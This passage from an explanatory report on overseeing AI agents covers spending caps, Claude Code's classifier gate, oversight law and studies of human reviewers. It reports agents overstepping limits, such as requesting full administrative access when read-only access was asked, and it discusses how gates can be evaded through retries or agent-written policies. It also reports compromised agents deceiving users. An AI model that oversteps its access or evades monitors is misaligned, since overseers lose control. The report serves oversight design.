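where *r* is the highest number of payments a day, *c* the limit per payment and *C* the daily cap. Over ten days, the cap reduces the maximum from $20 million to $3 million. That is still a lot of money, so the firm would probably want a monthly cap too, and a cap for each supplier equal to the value of its open orders. The supplier cap would stop the agent from paying for goods that nobody ordered, even on a quiet day with plenty of room left in the total.

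The payment system should keep a single running total for all the firm's agents, because separate totals would multiply the cap by the number of agents. It should also reserve the money as soon as it accepts a payment, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both use the last $5,000.

Terminal 3's payroll agent has such a cap. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation that covers only that cycle. It states which employee records the agent may use and which expense claims qualify, and it caps the combined bank transfer at total base salaries plus a margin. Payroll is an easy case because the firm knows roughly what the total should be. Supplier invoices vary more, and a cap that is too tight will block genuine payments in a busy December. Someone will then raise it and may forget to lower it in January.

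Information is much harder to cap than money, because a payment system can add up dollars but there is no comparable unit for what an agent has learned. An agent may have permission to read each of a firm's order records, price lists and emails, and still combine them into something the firm never meant anyone to have. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits what an agent accumulates in this way based on its task.

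### How an automated gate works

Lists of permitted actions and numerical limits can't settle every case. A user who tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" might mean the copies on one computer or the ones the whole team shares. Fixed rules can require approval for every deletion, which brings back the prompts, or allow deletions and risk removing branches the user wanted to keep. An automated gate instead has a second AI model judge the proposed action before it runs.

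Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. Its basic design appears in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an early version:

1. Low-risk actions skip the gate. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes afterwards with version-control software.
2. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to the second model, called the classifier. It gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, along with the rules. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because hostile instructions usually arrive there.
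3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again with more careful reasoning. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.
4. When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision back to a person. If no person is present, it ends the run.

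Withholding so much from the classifier means it can't check some facts. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number through a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against hostile text. More recent versions give the classifier some of the missing facts, such as whether the agent is about to discard work that the user hasn't saved to the project's history.

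Under the default rules, the gate always blocks *data exfiltration*, which means sending private code, passwords or other sensitive data outside the systems the user trusts. According to Anthropic, even an explicit request from the user doesn't lift this block while auto mode is on. A clear instruction can lift other blocks. For example, "Clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code, but a direct request to overwrite it on a named branch does. Anthropic's documentation also lists a default block on merging code changes that no human has approved, so the automated gate protects a human checkpoint.

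Anthropic reports that one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A gate of this kind detected that the role went far beyond the request. A fixed rule could have blocked the role only if someone had thought to ban it beforehand.

The gate also lets through some actions it should block. Its early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly labelled it as something the user had agreed to. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the gate with artificial examples, and Anthropic's changes to strengthen it cut the miss rate on those from 12%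 to 7%. That was a different test, so it doesn't show how far the 17% has fallen.

### Fixed rules and AI judgement

IMDA advises firms to prefer fixed rules, especially for riskier actions, and to use AI-based controls where a risk is hard to define. For the invoice agent, fixed rules suit the amount, the supplier and the running total. An AI model works better for checking whether the goods on the invoice are those on the order when the supplier has described them differently.

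Fixed rules give the same result every time, and a firm can test them before relying on them. They fail when someone writes the wrong rule or when an action takes a form the rule's author did not foresee. Anthropic warns that rules that match the text of a command are not a security boundary, and recommends also running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach.

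An AI gate can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it will sometimes be wrong, even about familiar ones. If a gate missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that kept trying would have a 43% chance of getting one through in three attempts and a 98% chance in 20. The real figures are probably lower, because an agent's attempts tend to resemble each other, but the risk from retries is still a good reason to hand back to a person after three blocks. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for text quality but not for irreversible actions that an attacker can retry.

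Software rules and an AI gate work best together if the gate can only add restrictions. The gate could then hold back a $4,000 payment that looks odd even though it satisfies every rule, but it could never release a payment that the rules forbid. Claude Code's software applies its firmest rules, the "deny" rules, before the classifier gets the request, and the classifier cannot override them.

### Objections and replies

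The most obvious objection is that people no longer see the work. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, describes an imaginary agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. In the morning, someone glances at the logs and assumes all is well. But the agent also made three other changes, broader than anyone intended, and none of its limits required it to flag them. Similarly, if a firm lets invoices differ from orders by a few percent to allow for freight, an invoice agent could overpay every supplier by 3% without breaking a rule.

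The executive still prefers limits to approvals, and would have people check outcomes and whether the agent stayed within its limits. A clerk who compares a month of payments with a month of orders is more likely to find a 3% drift than a manager who approves invoices one at a time. But the firm has to give someone time to make the comparison, and skipping it doesn't delay payments the way a missing approval does.

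Another objection is that this approach gives control to whoever writes the rules. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, a company can set Claude Code to ignore individual employees' permission rules. This keeps protection consistent, but it also lets one administrator widen the powers of every agent in the company at once. Conversely, in auto mode, an employee's personal exception can override some of the organisation's blocks, so Anthropic tells companies to use centrally managed "deny" rules for anything that must never happen. In the invoice example, the accounts manager could once stop any payment but now depends on whoever maintains the policy engine.

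Supporters of software limits can answer that firms change these rules far less often than they make payments. A firm that raises its daily cap twice a year can require two signatures each time, test the new rule on last month's payments and record who agreed. The finance director would then review changes to the agent's authority, which seems a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of invoices a day.

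The reply is weaker if AI also writes the rules. Claude Code can draft its own list of trusted systems, based partly on commands the agent ran in recent sessions, and the user accepts or discards the draft as a whole. Surapani and colleagues point out that having a model write the policy that governs it is circular, since someone who manipulates the model could also widen its permissions. Accepting such a draft without reading it is the same mistake as approving a single command without reading it, but the consequences last much longer.

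The third objection applies only to AI gates. If the agent and the gate run on similar models, they may make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's gate uses Anthropic's Sonnet 5 by default and usually falls back on the agent's own model when Sonnet 5 is unavailable. In the early misses, the agent treated a vague request as permission for a drastic action, and so did the gate. These cases fit the objection but don't prove it, because a person reading the request might have made the same mistake.

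A firm can reduce the risk by using a different model for the gate and by having outsiders attack it, as Apollo Research did. Withholding the agent's explanations from the gate also helps, because the gate then evaluates the action independently. The best protection is a limit that involves no model. If both the agent and the gate accept a forged $80,000 invoice, the $5,000 limit still sends it to the accounts manager. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on.

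## Requiring human decisions by law

A firm that chooses to send its $80,000 invoices to the accounts manager could drop that rule next year. People who want the law to require some human decisions expect many firms to drop such rules, including firms whose managers would rather keep them. A legal duty would bind all the competitors in a market, so a firm wouldn't lose business to its rivals by complying.

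### How competition could wear checkpoints away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this argument. They start from the observation that economies serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A company that treats everyone badly runs short of staff and customers. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

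1. **AI can replace most human thinking.** Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI may outperform people at nearly all of that work too.
2. **Human review becomes a handicap.** Once AI makes better and faster decisions about investments and supplies, a company that insists on strict oversight falls behind one that hands over control.
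3. **Firms stop investing in people early.** A firm that expects agents to run its accounts in three years has little reason to train clerks now. By the time the agents arrive, the firm may have nobody else to do the work.
4. **Regulation favours AI.** Employers pay social contributions for their staff and follow rules on wages and safety. Few equivalent costs apply to AI.
5. **Firms that resist lose ground to firms that don't.** The result therefore doesn't depend on what any one manager wants.
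6. **The winners gain political influence.** They can use their profits to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

The second step matters most for checkpoints, and a small invented example shows when it holds. Suppose two rival manufacturers both have people check their agents' work. A firm that dropped the checks would save $1 million a year. It would also take $2 million of profit from a rival that kept them, because it could deliver faster. But it would lose an expected $2 million a year to mistakes and fraud. Its yearly profit would change like this:

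| | Rival keeps the checks | Rival drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the checks** | No change | −$2 million |
| **Firm drops the checks** | +$1 million | −$1 million |

Whatever the rival does, the firm is $1 million better off without the checks. But if both firms drop them, each ends up $1 million worse off than at the start. Both would gain from a law that made them keep the checks. If *s* is the saving, *m* the profit taken from a rival and *h* the expected loss, this trap exists when

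*s* < *h* < *s* + *m*

If *h* is higher than that, firms keep the checks without a law. If it is lower, both firms profit from dropping them, so a law would have to be justified by harm to other people.

The argument is weaker for the invoice agent. The manager approves only about 40 large payments a year, which takes little time and delays little business, while a single forged invoice could cost $80,000. A sensible firm would keep that checkpoint without being required to. Competition puts more pressure on checks that are frequent and slow down sales, such as having a person review each price change or credit application. Firms also leave out of their calculations the harm that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues, people's gradual loss of influence over the economy, because it hurts no single company much. These are predictions from incentives, and firms may behave differently under actual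 competition.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A serious accident or a political backlash could break that sequence, and a society that had just been through one might pass strict rules quickly. But this objection is less reassuring for a firm that has already let its clerks go, because a pause in AI progress wouldn't bring back their skills.

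### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

As a first remedy, they suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money that AI spends without supervision. The invoice agent shows why both measures are needed. At $240,000 a day over 250 working days, it pays out $60 million a year on its own. Even if all 40 of the large payments were for $80,000, the manager would approve only about 5% of the money. The manager decides every large payment, so people might still be in charge by the first measure, but the agent spends almost all the money without supervision.

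They also propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in particular fields, and restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. A progressive tax on revenue from AI would help pay for human participation in important sectors. Other proposals would give people more influence directly, for instance by requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable to people, or by developing AI delegates that represent a person's interests in fast-moving negotiations.

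Kulveit and colleagues expect the legal limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to get around it, and a country that gives up the gains from AI may lose ground to countries that don't. They also doubt that people can closely oversee AI labour, given its speed and scale. And if governments protect people from companies, people come to depend more on governments, which face similar pressures to replace people with AI. So the paper gives more support to the claim that voluntary checkpoints will erode than to the claim that legal ones will last.

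### A ban on fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the risks of individual systems, not on competition. It sorts agents into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written, and at the third it chooses a tool and how to use it. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop, but people still decide what tools exist. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

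"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that developers should stop short of full autonomy, which it defines as the ability to write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. It argues that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people hand over control, and that an agent able to write its own code might override the limits people set. It finds many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by comparing separate warning systems. The paper acknowledges that some researchers favour fully autonomous systems, for example to help solve global problems, but argues that people should keep some control even over such powerful AI.

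The analysis draws on earlier research and companies' descriptions of their products. It doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so it supports the direction of the trend better than it supports an exact cutoff.

A ban on the fifth level would also draw the line in an odd place for an enterprise. The invoice agent is on the fourth level because it works with a fixed set of tools, so the ban would not cover it even if the firm let it pay any amount to anyone. Coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run new code, and whether the ban would cover them depends on whether a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint. The danger of a payment depends much more on the bank account the agent can draw on than on whether it can program. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, more broadly, reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on where it operates, and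 these would suit the invoice agent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law that directly addresses human oversight of AI. It regulates both *providers*, which develop AI systems and sell them or put them into service under their own name, and *deployers*, which use them. Its oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 covers how providers must design such systems. In the current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

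- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

All five are abilities, so a system can satisfy the list without containing a single checkpoint. It can make thousands of decisions that nobody looks at, as long as a suitable person could have stepped in.

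A regulator could conclude that Article 14 implies prior approval for actions that take effect within a second and cannot be undone, though the text leaves this to interpretation. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, and the ability to override such an action is of little use unless the agent waits before taking it.

The Act requires a human decision for some biometric identification. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect also need authorisation in most cases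 from a judge or a similar authority, and they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based only on the system's output.

Article 26 otherwise sets out the general duties of deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that this year's reforms left the duties on instructions and oversight staff unchanged.

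The duty to follow instructions could create checkpoints indirectly. If a provider's instructions for a recruitment agent require a person to approve every rejection, an employer that skips the approval breaks the law. But a provider that includes this requirement may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the competitive pressure moves from the deployer to the provider. Article 26 also sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Microsoft's single manager with hundreds of agents wouldn't automatically break it, although a regulator could reasonably ask whether that manager has the necessary support.

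### Which systems the Act covers, and when

*Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, managing workers, education, essential services and law enforcement. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, and examples from the European Commission are consistent with that. A system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement, for instance, falls outside the rules on public benefits because those rules protect individuals. The invoice agent could fall under the Act if the firm also used it to rate its clerks' performance, since monitoring workers is on the list.

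The AI Act's list covers credit when the applicant is a person. A bank that adopts Microsoft's last phase and lets agents approve consumer loans will need trained overseers who can override the decisions, but the Act won't require any of them to look at a particular refusal. The bank has no such duties under this part of the list for agents that assess loans to companies.

A system can be high-risk even with a person at the end of the process. In another of the Commission's examples, software that flags possible fraud in benefit applications is high-risk, even though a case handler then investigates, because the flag affects who faces delay or refusal. But software that only summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. The Act's labelling rules may work similarly. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation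 complexity*, the duty to label certain AI-written text apparently applies only if no person has reviewed or edited it. These exemptions give firms a reason to keep a human reviewer, but also to choose one who does very little.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

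Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and keep using it without the new oversight duties. How long this exemption lasts may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, because vendors often replace the models their agents use.

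The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) officially attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. The same law softened a duty on staff training. Firms once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform came amid talk of cutting burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the changes only bought time.

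The delay shows that a legal checkpoint can be postponed by 16 months before it has stopped any decisions. A supporter of Kulveit and colleagues could also treat it as an early case of competition weakening the law itself, but one postponement is too little evidence for that, particularly as the requirements for human oversight survived and the new dates are fixed.

The Act partly addresses foreign competition. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, it also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. An American lender that scores European applicants will have the same duties as a European bank. A foreign manufacturer that runs its back office without human reviewers and exports cheaper goods to Europe probably won't have them, because its customers receive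 the goods, not its AI's output.

### Laws that come closer to a required human decision

Some older or narrower laws go further than the AI Act. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In practice, a lender can often let software refuse a loan, and a human decides only if the applicant asks.

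The EU's highest court made this rule harder to avoid in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A firm may therefore still be subject to the rule even if an employee signs whatever the software recommends.

The right to contest a decision is useful even when no human approved the decision beforehand. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be open to challenge, traceable to a responsible person, and within the limits of what that person delegated. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. Even where the right exists, it helps only people who know about the decision and have time to object, and it does little for a firm whose agent has already paid a thief.

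China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, similarly lets people refuse fully automated decisions that have a major effect on their rights and interests. It protects the individuals affected by a decision, so it too has little to do with payments between companies.

The clearest legal checkpoint is California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Under the act, a health insurer may not let software deny, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision in each case, however accurate the software is, and the patient doesn't have to ask for this.

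| Law | Must a person decide? | Would it cover the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, general oversight duties (from December 2027) | No, but people must be able to override or stop the system | No |
| **EU AI Act**, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Yes, two people must confirm a match, with exceptions | No |
| **GDPR**, Article 22 | Sometimes, often only after the affected person asks | Rarely; perhaps if it cut off a self-employed supplier |
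| **China's Personal Information Protection Law** | If the affected person refuses a purely automated decision | Rarely, for the same reason |
| **California's Physicians Make Decisions Act** | Yes, before the insurer denies, delays or changes care | No |

All of these laws protect individuals from decisions that go against them. The main danger with the invoice agent is a payment the firm should have refused, and the firm bears most of that loss, so lawmakers have good reason to leave the risk to the firm. The laws' narrow scope matters more if the concern is that companies as a whole will stop depending on human judgment, since most of what a company does involves no decision about a particular individual.

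### Human oversight as cover for a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that rules like these can do harm. The policies require people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't do. They also make it easier to adopt systems that should never have been approved, because a person is supposedly in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

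The same could happen in a company. A bank might buy a credit agent that wrongly rejects many applicants, and assign one loan officer to confirm 300 refusals a day. The bank could then tell its regulator that a person makes every decision. Without the legal requirement, it might have had to show that the agent was accurate. Some firms already treat oversight as paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document who oversees their AI systems tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

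The AI Act partly answers Green's complaint because it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. Article 14 treats oversight as a protection especially against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* cautions that oversight isn't meant as a catch-all. A bank still has to make sure its overseers have the competence and authority to disagree, although the Act sets no test of whether they ever do.

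Green's own remedy is also a legal one. He would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Companies don't normally submit their software to a public vote, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence. It could require the bank to slip known errors into the loan officer's queue and report how many the officer caught, as Weber and Taneja recommend for firms that promote their agents. It could also ask for the override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change. A rate near zero, together with missed test errors, would be strong evidence that the oversight isn't working. Green's argument is therefore a strong one against a law that merely requires a signature, but a much weaker one against a law that requires proof of effective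 review.

A different reply draws on one of Kulveit and colleagues' reasons for wanting people involved, which is that officials and soldiers can question or refuse orders. This limits what an institution can do to people, even if its staff are poor at spotting technical errors. Loan officers who notice that their bank has started turning away a whole neighbourhood can object, leak or resign. But an officer who confirms 300 refusals a day without reading them won't notice. This benefit, too, depends on giving reviewers enough time and standing to say no.

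### Lists that go out of date

A law that reserves certain decisions for people must list them, and a list written today may fit badly in five years. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that made purchases on their own. By May 2026, SAP had announced agents for accounts payable. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties for the uses in Annex III will not apply until 40 months after that.

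Supporters can answer that the better lists name decisions instead of technologies. Refusing someone a loan or medical treatment was serious long before AI agents existed, and will still be serious when today's models are obsolete. California's law would apply equally to a simple scoring program and a team of agents. Regulators can also update a list without starting again. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within its eight existing areas. Company payments fit none of them, so adding the invoice agent would probably take a new law.

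Lawmakers could instead write a general rule, for example that a person must approve any action that is both irreversible and likely to cause serious harm. Such a rule would cover new kinds of agent as they appear. But each firm would classify its own actions first, and it would have a financial interest in the answer. The IAPP finds the same weakness under the AI Act, where many teams have opinions about whether a system is high-risk but no written decision they could defend. A list of specific decisions is cruder but harder to evade, because a bank can't easily argue that refusing a mortgage isn't a credit decision.

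A list can also become outdated by still requiring people for decisions that agents have come to make better. If software eventually judged medical claims more accurately than tired physicians, California's rule could delay care or produce more wrong refusals. Lawmakers could limit this risk by making each requirement expire after a few years unless a comparison of human reviewers and agents supported renewing it. The insurers and banks that would save money if a requirement expired would hold most of the data for that comparison, so the law would also have to give independent researchers access to it.

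## Whether human reviewers catch harmful actions

Laws that require a person to make certain decisions, and firms' own approval rules, are based on the assumption that the person will usually stop a harmful action. If an accounts manager would approve nine out of ten forged invoices, sending large payments to the manager for approval adds delay and very little protection.

Human reviewers may miss harmful actions because of two familiar problems, automation bias and habituation. Habituation means that people pay less attention to a request the more often they have seen it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add a slower effect that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Researchers have now measured how people review AI agents'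 work, though mostly with agents that write code.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated gate blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

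The gate blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the gate allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the gate could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the gate alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

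Testers refused only six (5.2%) of the 116 commands that the gate missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes were unrelated to the gate's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Commands that got past the gate were therefore more likely to get past people too, which makes human review less useful as a second check.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. An accounts manager who approved a payment every minute would reach the fiftieth in less than an hour. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who click through quickly also see more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

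The testers had no stake in the code, and an engineer whose own company's database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the command was clearly dangerous. Both facts should have made the command easier to catch. The experiment covered only one type of harm, a single bad command, so it's weak evidence about whether reviewers would catch forged invoices or unfair loan refusals. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the gate and published the experiment to explain why it was making the gate the default. The gap is still very large. Even if real users caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, compared with the gate's 89%.

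A more important limit for an enterprise is that the testers had little information beyond the command. An accounts manager may know that the factory never received the machine on an $80,000 invoice, or can phone the supplier and ask. The experiment doesn't measure what a reviewer adds with this outside knowledge, which is probably the best reason to keep a person at a checkpoint that already has a gate.

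Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the gate on. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may prefer to approve each step. Both percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

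### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for a task. Many also stop answering prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which were among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

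It makes sense that people engage more with plans than with prompts about single commands. A plan concerns a task the user has just set, so the user usually has an opinion about it already. It also comes once per task, before any work has begun. A prompt about a single command interrupts the work, and the user has to work out what a technical detail does before refusing it.

The 39% and 97% figures show where people exercise judgment, which is useful for placing a checkpoint. But the 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, and the 39% doesn't measure how much harm they catch, since a user can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. Nobody has slipped dangerous steps into plans and counted how many users notice.

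Reviewers who approve a plan can also miss harmful actions if the agent then departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A firm that moves its checkpoint from single actions to plans therefore needs software that holds the agent to the approved plan.

For the invoice agent, the plan could be the next day's payment run. The accounts manager would see the total for each supplier, with unusual amounts at the top, and could remove or change payments before approving the run. The payment system would then release only the approved payments. A single forged $4,000 invoice would probably still get through, but five from one supplier would be much easier to spot in these totals than among 400 separate prompts. IMDA likewise suggests letting people edit a plan where a yes or no would be too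 crude, and asking for a written reason before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action.

### Months of reviewing agents' code

The testers in Anthropic's experiment worked for one session, whereas Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people over seven months of 2025. Each person reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects. The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths, covering 11,429 reviews in total. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Formal requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving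 and 28% became stricter.

The agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during those months, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality. They still think habituation is the better explanation. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments.

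This evidence doesn't separate the two explanations very well. If only the agents improved, approval would rise for their code and not for code by people, and reviewers would have less to comment on. The study does show that people's review of agents changes with experience, and that an approval in month seven may not mean the same as one in month one. But even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes outright and commented on most of the others without giving a verdict, so they weren't approving everything by reflex.

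### Confident reviewers and hidden faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which the researchers knew which code was wrong. Each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements in the other two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

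In the first round, participants found and fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults (27.8%). After being shown how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round. The feedback, practice, or both may have helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden faults and beginners 16.7%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

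The participants mostly didn't realise when they had missed something. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five after 34 of the 43 misses with ratings (79%), so a firm can't identify its bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Review time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code.

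Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this difference holds up, it is worrying, because a single good result would be enough to relax a reviewer who has just seen the agent fail, and a reliable agent produces good results nearly all the time. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and earlier exposure to a visible failure made no difference overall.

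Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### When asking more often makes a firm less safe

If attention runs down with use, each question about a harmless action makes the reviewer a little worse at the next question. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with 125 actions by coding agents, weighted towards difficult cases. The model assumes that a reviewer who has already handled *ℓ* requests catches a dangerous one with probability

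*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, half of the dangerous actions after 50 requests, and 20% after 65 or more. In the simulation, sending all 125 actions to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that software scored as riskiest let 42% through, even though the software then allowed some dangerous actions by itself.

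That result follows from the assumed curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. The curve overestimates how many dangerous commands a fresh reviewer catches, given that Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on. But their decline to 5% supports the general idea, since it would mean that after 50 prompts, nearly all of them harmless, a reviewer would miss about 70% of the dangerous commands they would otherwise have caught.

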